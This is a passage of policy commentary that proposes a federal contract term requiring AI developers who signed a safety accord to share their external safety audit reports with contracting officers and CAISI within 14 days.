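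The accord's four layers contain no link to purchasing either. They don't mention federal contracts, solicitations or suppliers, and the closest the quoted text comes is a hope that safe development "builds trust with customers and the public". The December commitments don't make a federal sale depend on meeting the deadlines. An agency could supply the link itself with a short term:

> The contractor shall give the contracting officer and CAISI a copy of each report by its external safety auditor within 14 days of receiving it. The first report is due by June 30, 2027. Each report shall name the models the auditor examined, including any the contractor has not released.

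The term adds the missing completion date and sends the evidence to people who can interpret it. A signatory would have little reason to call it burdensome, because it has already promised to hire the auditor. The agency could give bidders credit for accepting the term instead of requiring it. Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers could then still compete, but would have a reason to hire their own auditors. If a developer's board received a damning report on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, CAISI would have it within two weeks, even if the company never announced the model.
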